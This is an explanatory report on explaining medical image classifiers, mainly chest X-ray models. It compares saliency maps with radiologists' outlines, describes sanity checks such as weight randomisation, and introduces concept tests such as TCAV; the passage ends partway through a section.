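# Explaining medical image classifiers with clinical concepts: methods tested on radiographs, and their limits

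## What it means to explain a model that reads X-rays

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as an X-ray, and returns a score for each condition on a fixed list, or a grade for the severity of one condition. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of labelled examples and store what they learn as millions of numbers. Nobody can read the reason for a score from those numbers. Explaining such a model means showing people what in the image its score depends on. Doctors want an explanation so they can check a prediction against what they know of the disease. Developers want one because a model can be "right for the wrong reason" (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*). Its score may depend on a scanner artefact or a practice specific to one hospital.

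Concept-based explanation tries to explain a model in words that doctors already use, such as "bone spur" or "enlarged heart". A concept here is a property that people name and use in judging an image.

### From pixels to a score

A computer represents a radiograph as a grid of brightness values, one per pixel. The chest X-ray classifier in *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) takes a grid of 320 by 320 pixels, or 102,400 in total, and outputs 14 probabilities, one for each label, such as an enlarged heart or a fractured bone.

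A convolutional network, the usual design for images, processes an image in layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights across the previous layer's output and records how strongly the local pattern at each position matches each grid. The record for one grid is called a feature map. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine these into larger and more specific patterns. The numbers a layer computes for a given image are called its activations. They change with every image, while the weights stay fixed after training.

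The last layer computes a score by multiplying each activation by a weight, then adding up the products and a constant. For example, with just two activations, 0.8 and 0.5, weights of 3 and −2, and a constant of −1, the score is 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.4. A standard function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts any score to a probability between 0 and 1, so 0.4 becomes about 0.60. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the network's weights to move these probabilities closer to the labels. Nobody specifies which patterns the network should compute along the way, which is why it needs explaining afterwards.

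Many explanation methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one of the numbers used to compute it changes slightly. In the toy example, the gradient of the total with respect to the first activation is 3, since raising that activation by 0.01 raises the total by 0.03. The same calculation can run back through every layer to the pixels. If a pixel has a gradient of 0.2, brightening it by 0.01 raises the total by roughly 0.002. A negative gradient means that brightening the pixel slightly lowers the total.

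A gradient describes only the effect of small changes around one image. Brightening one pixel of a bone spur may barely change the score, even if removing the whole spur would halve it. The squeezing function also distorts the gradient. The probability changes with the total at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the same pixel looks about 25 times less influential at 0.99 than at 0.5. Researchers therefore often take the gradient of the total instead of the probability.

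### Findings, diagnoses and the labels that mix them

Radiologists distinguish findings from diagnoses. A finding is a concept visible on the image, and a diagnosis is the disease a doctor infers from the findings and everything else known about the patient.

Consolidation is a finding on an image and pneumonia is a diagnosis, though people outside medicine easily take them for the same thing. The *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier, MacMahon and colleagues, 2024) defines consolidation as lung tissue in which fluid or other material has replaced the air, so that the area looks evenly whiter on a radiograph. It classes the word as a descriptor that leaves the cause open, since the material could be pus, blood or tumour. Pneumonia, in the same glossary, is a diagnostic term that typically means infection of the lung. It can appear as an opacity (any unspecific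 whiter area), sometimes with fluid around the lung. The American Thoracic Society's guideline, *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (2025), requires clinical signs and symptoms as well as imaging for the standard diagnosis. A classifier that receives only the X-ray lacks those signs and symptoms, so its pneumonia score can at best estimate how likely the diagnosis is given what the image shows.

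The datasets blur the distinction between findings and diagnoses. Irvin and colleagues chose 14 labels for their chest X-rays and followed the Fleischner Society's vocabulary where they could, but they included pneumonia, "despite being a clinical diagnosis", to capture images that suggested infection. Their list gives consolidation, a finding, the same rank as pneumonia. Anyone who wants to explain a model's pneumonia score by its consolidation score therefore has to add the inference from consolidation to pneumonia, which the list leaves out.

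Three collections of radiographs supply most of the data in this field:

- The Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running US study of knee osteoarthritis, enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 and X-rayed both knees at the start and then yearly, according to the NYU Data Catalog's *Osteoarthritis Initiative* entry.
- CheXpert holds 224,316 chest radiographs of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital.
- MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 chest radiographs from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, published them in an ordinary image format with the same 14 labels as CheXpert.

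The knee labels come from a central grading of the study's X-rays. *Different osteoarthritis progression rates within early-stage knee osteoarthritis*, for example, uses those readings. For the two chest collections, software extracted the labels from reports that radiologists had written during routine care.

The CheXpert software uses rules to search a report's summary for phrases that match a label, classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain from the surrounding words, and merge the mentions into one value per label. If the report never mentions a condition, the software leaves that label blank, which is weaker evidence of absence than a statement that the condition is absent. Radiologists often hedge, and the labels record that uncertainty. In CheXpert's training set, 4,576 studies have a positive label for pneumonia and 15,658 have an uncertain one. Phrases like "atelectasis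 versus consolidation" (atelectasis is a collapse of part of the lung) make both labels uncertain, although Irvin and colleagues found that radiologists who reviewed such images often settled on atelectasis alone.

The labelling software also makes errors. Johnson and colleagues compared its output with a radiologist's hand labels for 687 MIMIC-CXR reports. The CheXpert tool detected nearly every mention of pneumonia, but it correctly marked pneumonia as absent in only 71 percent of the 83 reports that ruled it out. Its "uncertain" labels for pneumonia matched the radiologist's about 40 percent of the time. In concept-based explanation, such errors can affect both the concepts and the diagnoses, because researchers often take both from the same reports. A model's "consolidation" score may then reflect how radiologists write as much as the state of the lung. For a more reliable test, Irvin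 and colleagues asked radiologists to label two smaller sets from the images themselves, with three readers for 200 studies and five for another 500.

### Two measures of accuracy

For yes-or-no labels, most studies report the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, a model might score five X-rays, giving 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients with pneumonia and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three without. There are six ways to pair a patient with pneumonia and a patient without. The 0.9 is higher than all three scores for patients without pneumonia, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the model orders five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

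AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores would leave it at 0.83, even though the probabilities would then mean something quite different. AUROC also doesn't show what the order is based on. If one hospital treats sicker patients and prints its own marker on the film, a model can rank patients well by the marker. The marker is then a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't evidence of the disease.

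Grades need a different measure because a prediction can miss by a little or a lot. Radiologists commonly grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4. Suppose four knees have true grades 0, 2, 3 and 4, and a model predicts 0, 3, 3 and 2. The errors are 0, 1, 0 and −2. Their squares are 0, 1, 0 and 4, which average 1.25. The root mean square error is the square root of that average, about 1.12 grades. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The average size of the errors, without squaring, is 0.75. Squaring gives large errors more weight, which suits a setting where calling a grade 4 knee a grade 2 is worse than being one grade off on two knees.

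### Pixels or concepts, afterwards or by design

Explanations of image classifiers fall into two broad families, according to what receives a score.

A saliency map, or heat map, scores each pixel or region by its influence on the model's output and shows the scores as colours over the image. Grad-CAM, the method that Irvin and colleagues used to illustrate their model, takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the gradient of the chosen score, adds them up and stretches the coarse result over the X-ray. The reader can see which area mattered but has to work out what about it mattered, which Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, list among the limitations of such maps. A bright patch over the lower left lung could indicate consolidation, fluid around the lung or a tube that happens to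 lie there. Li and Li (2026), in *From black-box prediction to transparent insight*, describe the same gap in liver imaging, where radiologists think in terms like "washout pattern" but the maps only highlight pixels.

Concept scores attach numbers to named clinical concepts. An explanation might show that the model's grade for a knee depends heavily on bone spurs and little on the narrowing of the joint. This is closer to what a radiologist would write, but it assumes that the number labelled "bone spur" really stands for bone spurs inside the model. Heat maps don't require this assumption because they don't label concepts. Somebody also has to choose the list of concepts, and if the model relies on a property missing from the list, the explanation will still use only the listed concepts.

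The other distinction is between explaining a model after training and building the explanation into it. Post hoc methods explain a trained model without changing it. They include Grad-CAM and methods that search a network's activations for traces of a concept. Concept bottleneck models have the explanation built in, because they first predict named concepts, then use only those to predict the label. Borra and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for models that are transparent by design and "explainability" for post hoc methods, whereas Salahuddin and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms.

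Post hoc methods take little effort and work on models that hospitals already own, but they calculate the explanation separately, so it may not reflect what the model does. Building concepts into the model takes more work, because experts have to label them for every training image, and Borra and colleagues add that transparent models often lack the capacity that complex images demand. In return, the model uses the concept scores to produce its output. The built-in explanation may still be inaccurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that a claim that a model is interpretable by design needs the same tests as any post hoc method. The paper is about language models, but its argument also applies to image classifiers.

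### Faithful or merely plausible

Those tests should establish whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, because an explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose a model detects pneumonia by the hospital's marker in the corner of the film. A heat map that highlights the consolidated lung would convince a radiologist but misrepresent the model. It would be more dangerous than a faithful map that highlights the corner, which would look wrong and so expose the fault. Even a medically correct explanation can be unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that, in tasks that combine images and text, a model can reach the right conclusion by a different route from the one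 a correct explanation describes.

Asking doctors whether an explanation makes sense, or showing that it helps them, cannot establish whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though the maps would contain no information about which words the model had used.

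Researchers cannot observe a model's reasons directly and check an explanation against them, so they rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still makes this point about current work. In one test, erasure, researchers delete the regions that a heat map ranks highest and see whether the model's score falls. This assumes that regions contribute more or less independently. It also produces images unlike any X-ray, so the score may drop because of the black square rather than the missing lung. Another test checks whether similar images with similar scores get similar explanations. A third compares models, on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way and should get the same explanation. That seems doubtful for radiographs, because one model could use the lung and another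 the marker, and they could still agree on every film from the hospitals in the test.

These tests are better at showing that an explanation is unfaithful than at confirming that it is faithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so anyone who looks hard enough will find images on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models, tasks and kinds of input an explanation is accurate enough to use.

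## Heat maps compared with radiologists on chest X-rays

A heat map of a chest X-ray can fail in three ways, each of which needs a different test. It may highlight an area where radiologists see no disease. It may depend so little on the model that a network with random weights would produce almost the same map. Or it may highlight the right area without showing what the network detected there.

### How a map comes out of a network

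The simplest map shows the gradient. Software runs the X-ray through the network and computes the gradient of one score, such as the score for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), with respect to every pixel. The size of each gradient, ignoring its sign, sets the colour of the pixel. The map is often noisy and can miss evidence altogether. Suppose a score rises one for one with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 0.8 the gradient is zero, although turning the pixel black would lower the score by 0.5.

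Integrated Gradients corrects for this by collecting gradients along a path. It starts from a baseline image, blends it step by step into the real X-ray, and computes the gradient at each step. For each pixel it then averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real brightness and its baseline brightness:

attribution = (x − b) × average gradient on the path from b to x

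Here x is the pixel's brightness in the X-ray and b is its brightness in the baseline. In the example, with a black baseline, brightness rises from 0 to 0.8. The gradient is 1 for the first five-eighths of the path and 0 after that, so it averages 0.625. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.5, the amount that the plain gradient missed. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline, as Cedro and Chlebus (2026) explain in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*.

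The usual baseline is a black image. A pixel that is black in the X-ray matches this baseline, so its attribution is zero however much the network relies on it. This is a problem when explaining a pneumothorax finding, because a pneumothorax is air, which looks dark on an X-ray.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, set out the arithmetic for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that many chest X-ray studies use. From a 320 by 320 image, its last layer computes 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells each. Grad-CAM proceeds in four steps:

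1. For each feature map, average the gradient of the score over the 100 cells. This gives one weight per feature map.
2. At each cell, multiply the value of every feature map by its weight and add up the products.
3. Set negative totals to zero, which removes evidence against the finding.
4. Stretch the 10 by 10 grid over the X-ray, so that each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide.

With only two feature maps, weighted 2 and −1, a cell with values 0.6 and 0.3 gets 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. A cell with values 0.1 and 0.5 gets 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which becomes 0.

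DenseNet-121 averages each feature map over the image and computes the score as a weighted sum of these averages plus a constant. Before the third step, the cell totals therefore add up to the score minus that constant, apart from a fixed factor. This means Grad-CAM shows where the evidence for the score lies on the last layer's grid. It is less informative about pixels, because a cell's value can depend on a much larger part of the X-ray than the square coloured on the map.

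### The CheXlocalize benchmark

The best-known comparison with radiologists appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta led the study, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Two radiologists outlined ten pathologies on the 668 test radiographs of CheXpert, the Stanford collection, and these outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the same pathologies and marked the most representative point of each, to provide a human benchmark for the heat maps. Both groups knew which pathologies were present. The team left out pneumonia because it is a clinical diagnosis.

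The researchers ran seven methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, and scored the heat maps in two ways. To measure overlap, they used a threshold to turn each map into a region, then divided the area it shared with the reference outline by the total area the two covered. If the region covers 300 pixels, the outline covers 200 and they share 100, the overlap is 100/400, or 0.25. The hit rate, a more lenient measure, is how often the map's brightest pixel falls inside the outline.

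Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best but still fell well short of the radiologists. Across the ten pathologies, its overlap was on average 24.0 percent lower than the human benchmark in relative terms, and its hit rate was 29.4 percent lower, also in relative terms. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) leaves out support devices and reports average hit rates for the other nine pathologies of 59.9 percent for Grad-CAM and 80.1 percent for the radiologists.

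Lung lesions had the widest gap, with overlap 76.2 percent below the benchmark and hit rate 65.9 percent below. Grad-CAM generally did worse on pathologies that were small, elongated or irregularly shaped. The coarse grid is a likely reason, since stretching a few hundred cells over a radiograph about 2,000 pixels wide produces a blob. When a finding appeared in several places, the map often merged them into one area.

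The results for support devices (pacemakers, tubes and catheters) suggest that size is not the only factor in how well heat maps agree with radiologists. The classifier detected these devices with an AUROC of 0.969, among its highest, but its heat maps mostly highlighted other areas. The overlap was only 0.163, and the brightest pixel fell on a device about 36 percent of the time.

For atelectasis and consolidation, Grad-CAM overlapped the reference outlines more than the benchmark radiologists did, by 128.1 percent for consolidation. This does not show that Grad-CAM finds consolidation better than they do, since it did not significantly beat their hit rate for any pathology. The edges of a hazy area are also a matter of judgement, and the two groups of radiologists drew them differently. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, found that across all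 pathologies the benchmark group's outlines typically had about 68 percent of the area of the reference outlines. A broad heat map can overlap a large reference outline better than a tight, careful outline does, which may explain some of Grad-CAM's higher overlap.

### What a fixed guess would score

Hearts and lungs are in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray, so a heat map can score well without finding anything specific to the patient. Qiu measured this by drawing a box around the hot region of each map and moving it, at the same size, to the centre of the image or to another position. If the moved box scores as well as the original, the location the map highlighted did not improve its score.

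A fixed box met the study's loosest standard every time for enlarged hearts in ChestX-ray14, a large collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On the other seven findings with radiologists' boxes, Grad-CAM and its close relative, class activation mapping, reliably beat the moved boxes on only two to four. When Qiu ran the same test on the CheXlocalize radiologists, they passed it on four to seven of the seven or eight findings for which a fixed box did not already meet the standard, depending on how the boxes were drawn and which group served as the reference. The test is hard, but radiologists can pass it more often than the maps do.

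In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) had already tried a simpler fixed guess, averaging the radiologists' outlines from the training and validation images into one mask that they used for every test X-ray. They compared eight heat-map methods with this mask and with two networks trained directly on locations: a U-Net on outlines of pneumothorax and a RetinaNet on boxes around pneumonia.

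The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) compares a heat map with the radiologist's region by treating each pixel as a yes-or-no prediction. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the region, and recall is the share of the region that the map highlights. A map scores higher when it covers the region without highlighting pixels outside it, and a perfect score is 1.

On pneumothorax, the average mask scored 0.142. Only XRAI did significantly better, at 0.224. It builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions of the image instead of single pixels. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the mask, while plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were worse. The U-Net scored 0.404. The order was similar for pneumonia, with 0.465 for the average mask, 0.519 for XRAI and 0.596 for the RetinaNet.

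The U-Net and RetinaNet had an advantage because they were trained on images in which radiologists had marked the disease, while the classifiers learned only from labels. This would make the comparison unfair as a test of explanations, but Arun and colleagues were making a practical point. Clinical researchers use heat maps to find disease, and networks trained to locate disease do this better.

### A misplaced map may be an accurate one

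Saporta and colleagues warn that their experiment cannot separate two possible causes of poor location scores. The model may use the right part of the lung while the heat map highlights the wrong part, in which case a hospital might reject a sound model because of a bad map. Or the model may depend on something else in the image, and the map correctly shows that. The model and the map could also both be wrong.

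Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest tube. Arun and colleagues note that a tube in the image implies the condition, even though much of the tube lies outside the radiologist's outline. If a classifier relied on the tube, a faithful heat map would score lower because it would highlight areas outside that outline.

A map can also agree better with radiologists while describing the classifier less well. Qiu built such a map, called PACE, by multiplying the classifier's map by one from a separate network trained without disease labels. This second map scores how unusual each patch of the X-ray looks compared with the same patch in 1,000 other X-rays. Under the study's usual rule for drawing boxes, PACE reached an overlap of at least 0.1 with 64 percent of the radiologists' boxes, compared with 57 percent for Grad-CAM.

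Qiu tested how well each map described the classifier by covering one square of a 16 by 16 grid at a time and recording how much the classifier's score changed. Qiu then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the map's values for the squares, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Grad-CAM scored 0.20 and PACE 0.15. This test has the usual weakness of erasure, but PACE came last on all three networks Qiu tried, as one would expect of a map that mixes in information the classifier never had.

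### Scrambling the model

If location cannot settle whether a heat map describes the model, one can change the model and see whether the map changes too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests. The first replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a new network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised those labels. A map that stays the same in either test cannot be explaining what the model learned.

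On everyday photographs and small images of digits and clothing, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, when the network's weights became random. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative signs in the maps changed almost at once, but the bird in the photograph was still visible after much of the network had become random, so a viewer judging by eye might have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

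Arun and colleagues applied the random-weights test to chest X-rays. They measured similarity on a scale from 0 (no shared structure) to 1 (identical) and set the pass mark at the average similarity between maps of two different X-rays. After complete randomisation a map should be no closer to the original than that. These are their figures for five of the eight methods:

| Method | Pneumothorax: similarity (pass mark) | Pneumonia: similarity (pass mark) |
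|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.250 (0.239), fail | 0.173 (0.200), pass |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 (0.239), fail | 0.230 (0.212), fail |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435), pass | 0.369 (0.542), pass |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359), pass | 0.234 (0.299), pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631), fail | 0.723 (0.646), fail |

Several of these verdicts depend on a difference of a hundredth of a point or less. Guided backpropagation, which failed in tests by Adebayo and colleagues, passes here, but only once the very last layer has been randomized. The result for XRAI on pneumothorax is much clearer. XRAI located disease better than the other methods, but it produced nearly the same map from a network with randomized weights.

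A likely reason is that XRAI first divides the X-ray into regions and then ranks them, so the shapes in its map come from the image, whatever the network has learned. The ranking does depend somewhat on the model, since XRAI's maps matched the radiologists' regions better with the trained network than with the random one. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image, and on pneumonia its maps matched the boxes better with the random network.

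Arun and colleagues also tested whether two separately trained networks produced similar maps for the same X-ray, both when the networks had the same design and when their designs differed. Most methods did poorly, and all eight failed at least one of the four criteria (location, sensitivity to the network's weights, and these two kinds of consistency). The consistency tests are harder to interpret than the others, since two networks that rely on different cues ought to get different maps.

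Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task. In a picture of a single digit on a blank background, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A correct map of the trained network would highlight it, but a random network may also respond to it because it stands out. The two maps would then match even if the method were fully sensitive to the model.

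Yona and Greenfeld tested this by designing tasks in which only part of the image determined the right answer. In one, a network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. In the paired images, guided backpropagation also highlighted the photograph that mattered. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle that a map must depend on the model, but they conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

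Their objection is partly valid for chest X-rays, because the lungs and heart fill the same part of every frame. But it is not a full defense of XRAI, because the correct map for pneumonia covers one patch of lung, and a random network has no information about which patch that is.

Passing the test also proves little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses one to complement other tests. Grad-CAM is almost guaranteed to pass in a network like DenseNet-121, because it combines the feature maps using the last layer's weights. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised only that layer, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to 0.03.

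### Tests on newer models

In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues found that heat maps still located findings less accurately than radiologists, as Saporta and colleagues had reported. They trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches, on the NIH collection and tested both on 520 findings from CheXlocalize. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5 percent of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1 percent with the transformer, compared with 88.8 percent for the radiologists. Grad-CAM is less suited to transformers, which may partly explain the transformer's lower figure.

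Cedro and Chlebus compared 11 models, with about 7 million to 303 million weights, using five heat-map methods on two sets of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs. In most comparisons, the larger models' maps agreed no better with the experts' outlines than the smaller models' did. Some models predicted well even though almost none of the map fell inside the outline.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a sensible-looking heat map indicates a correct prediction. For each finding a model reported, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest, with a map spread evenly over the image scoring 1. DenseNet-121's maps typically scored about 1.6, whether the report was correct or not. At the training hospital, this score distinguished correct from incorrect reports no better than chance (AUROC 0.484), while the model's own confidence reached 0.646. At two hospitals in Hanoi,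 the score did better than chance (0.618) but still worse than confidence (0.685). Adding the map to a confidence-based check set up at the training hospital never raised the check's AUROC by more than 0.011. Even when a confident report is wrong, it rests on strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence is usually in the chest too.

In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians rated 100 Grad-CAM maps for plausibility and gave them an average of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 maps came from correct predictions, so the review could not show whether maps for incorrect predictions are less plausible.

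Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, do no better. Many studies explain them with attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives each image patch when it combines information. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested several such models on CheXlocalize, including three versions of Google's MedGemma. No method placed more than 22 percent of its map inside the radiologists' outlines. The figure for DenseNet-121, an older classifier, was 21 percent with Grad-CAM, so it had little or no advantage on this measure.

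The difference was clearer when the researchers covered patches of the X-ray. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, MedGemma's attention maps had a slightly negative rank correlation with the patches that affected its answers, from −0.05 to −0.17 depending on the version. On a Vietnamese collection, the correlation was close to zero. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99 percent of the time, so the image had almost no effect for a map to explain.

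Instead of computing a heat map, researchers can ask the model to point to the pathology. Gosai and colleagues laid a grid over the CheXlocalize X-rays, told each model which pathology was present and asked for the square that best showed it. GPT-5 was right 49.7 percent of the time, GPT-4 39.1 percent and MedGemma 17.7 percent, compared with 11.9 percent for random choice. This tests whether a model can find a pathology it has been told about, but doesn't show what the model would have used to diagnose it.

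### The right place without the reason

Even a heat map that faithfully marks the right place may not show which feature the model responded to there. Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*, give the example of a CT scan showing a lung nodule, a small spot that may or may not be cancer. If a model scores the nodule as malignant and the heat map highlights its edge, the model may have responded to spiculation (fine spikes radiating outwards), lobulation (rounded bulges) or tissue texture. Radiologists assess these separately, but all three could produce the same highlighted edge. A doctor who sees that the edge is smooth cannot tell whether the model mistook something for spikes or responded to the texture.

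Grad-CAM loses the information about which feature produced a cell's value in its second step, when it adds up the feature maps, so a sharper map would not help. If one feature map responds to spikes and another to texture, and both have a weight of 1, a cell with values of 0.9 for spikes and 0 for texture gets a total of 0.9. A cell with 0 for spikes and 0.9 for texture gets the same total and appears in the same colour. Real feature maps seldom match single features this neatly, but DenseNet-121 has 1,024 of them and the heat map keeps only one number per cell. Pixel-based maps have the same limitation because they also give each location a single number.

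*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that existing maps often miss the evidence behind a model's answers, and proposed measuring the influence of named anatomical regions instead. A doctor can then see which region mattered, but not what the model detected there. To distinguish spikes from texture, a method has to examine the activations before Grad-CAM adds them together.

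## Testing a trained model for a concept: stripes, captions and retinal disease

Each feature map that Grad-CAM adds together may respond to something people have a name for. Researchers can check this by comparing each map with images in which people have already marked the concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this in *Network Dissection* for networks trained on everyday photographs.

### Naming single units

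A unit is the grid of weights that produces one feature map. Bau and colleagues collected photographs labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects such as lamps, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the 0.5 percent of positions across the collection where it responded most strongly. They then measured how much those positions overlapped with the outlines of each concept. If the best overlap exceeded 0.04, a low threshold, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept.

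For one network, raters judged the labels of units that people could name consistently. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37 percent of the automatic labels and 82 percent of the human ones.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures, using a rotation that preserves the layer's information. The number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent, so some concepts were represented by single units in the original network. Other concepts are spread over several units, and this method can miss them.

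Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMiner*, tried a similar approach on mammograms. They trained a network to classify patches of breast X-rays as normal, benign or malignant, then picked the 20 units that most often influenced each class. A unit's influence was its highest activation on an image multiplied by the weight connecting it to the class score. A radiologist and a medical physicist looked at the patches that activated each unit most. For 45 of the 60 units, at least one of them could name what the unit responded to. The names included "spiculation" and "benign vascular calcifications", although the training labels contained nothing so specific.

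In one case the network classified a benign mass as malignant, and its most influential unit was one the experts had named for calcified blood vessels, a benign sign. A radiologist who saw that name would have a reason to doubt the prediction. But the experts named each unit from the patches that activated it most, so the name may not fit weaker responses on ordinary mammograms.

### From a set of examples to a score

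A doctor usually starts with a concept and wants to know whether the model depends on it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed a method for this question, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It looks for a direction in a layer's activations, which can combine many units, and it works as follows:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images.
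2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations of one chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. It gives each activation a weight, and its boundary is flat: a line if there are two activations, a plane if there are three.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept images, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector (CAV), written v.
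5. For each image of the class in question, such as each zebra, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. Multiply it by v, number by number, and add up the products. The result is the image's sensitivity to the concept, gradient · v.
6. Count the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. This share is the TCAV score.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, a and b, and the boundary for stripes is the line 0.6a + 0.8b = 0.5. An image with activations of 0.7 and 0.6 gives 0.42 + 0.48 = 0.90, which is greater than 0.5, so it falls on the striped side. The vector v is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

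For one zebra photograph, the gradient of the zebra score is (0.4, −0.1). The sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.16, so moving the activations by 0.01 towards "striped" would raise the zebra score by about 0.0016. Another photograph has a gradient of (0.1, −0.2) and a sensitivity of 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.10. If seven of ten zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.7.

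Any two sets of images yield a vector, even two random sets, and a random vector can get an extreme score. In DenseNet-121, for example, the last feature maps feed into a weighted sum, so the gradient is the same for every image and almost any vector scores exactly 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time, and test whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from meaningless vectors. A mean reliably above 0.5 means that the concept tends to raise the class score, and one reliably below 0.5 means that it tends to lower it. The test filters out unstable vectors, but a stable vector may still represent something other than its labelled concept.

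On two widely used photograph classifiers, many results matched common sense. Red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. In one layer "dotted" also scored high for zebras, but it failed the significance test. Other results exposed biases, such as the concept "female" being highly relevant to the class "apron", though nobody had trained the network on gender. Using only 30 search-engine pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more for dumbbells than the other concepts they tried. This fits earlier work in which images generated to show what a network had learned about dumbbells included an arm.

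### Captions planted in photographs

Common sense is a weak check, because a network may have learned something that makes no sense to people. Kim and colleagues therefore built a case in which they knew roughly what the network relied on. They wrote a caption into each of a set of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each on a different version of the dataset. In one version, the caption always named the right class. In the others, they replaced a different share of the captions, up to all of them, with random words such as "rabbit".

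A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both. To estimate which it used, the researchers tested each network on photographs without captions. They concluded that a network had relied on the picture if its accuracy stayed high, and on the caption if its accuracy dropped. For each class, they then made one concept vector from pictures and another from captions on backgrounds of shuffled pixels.

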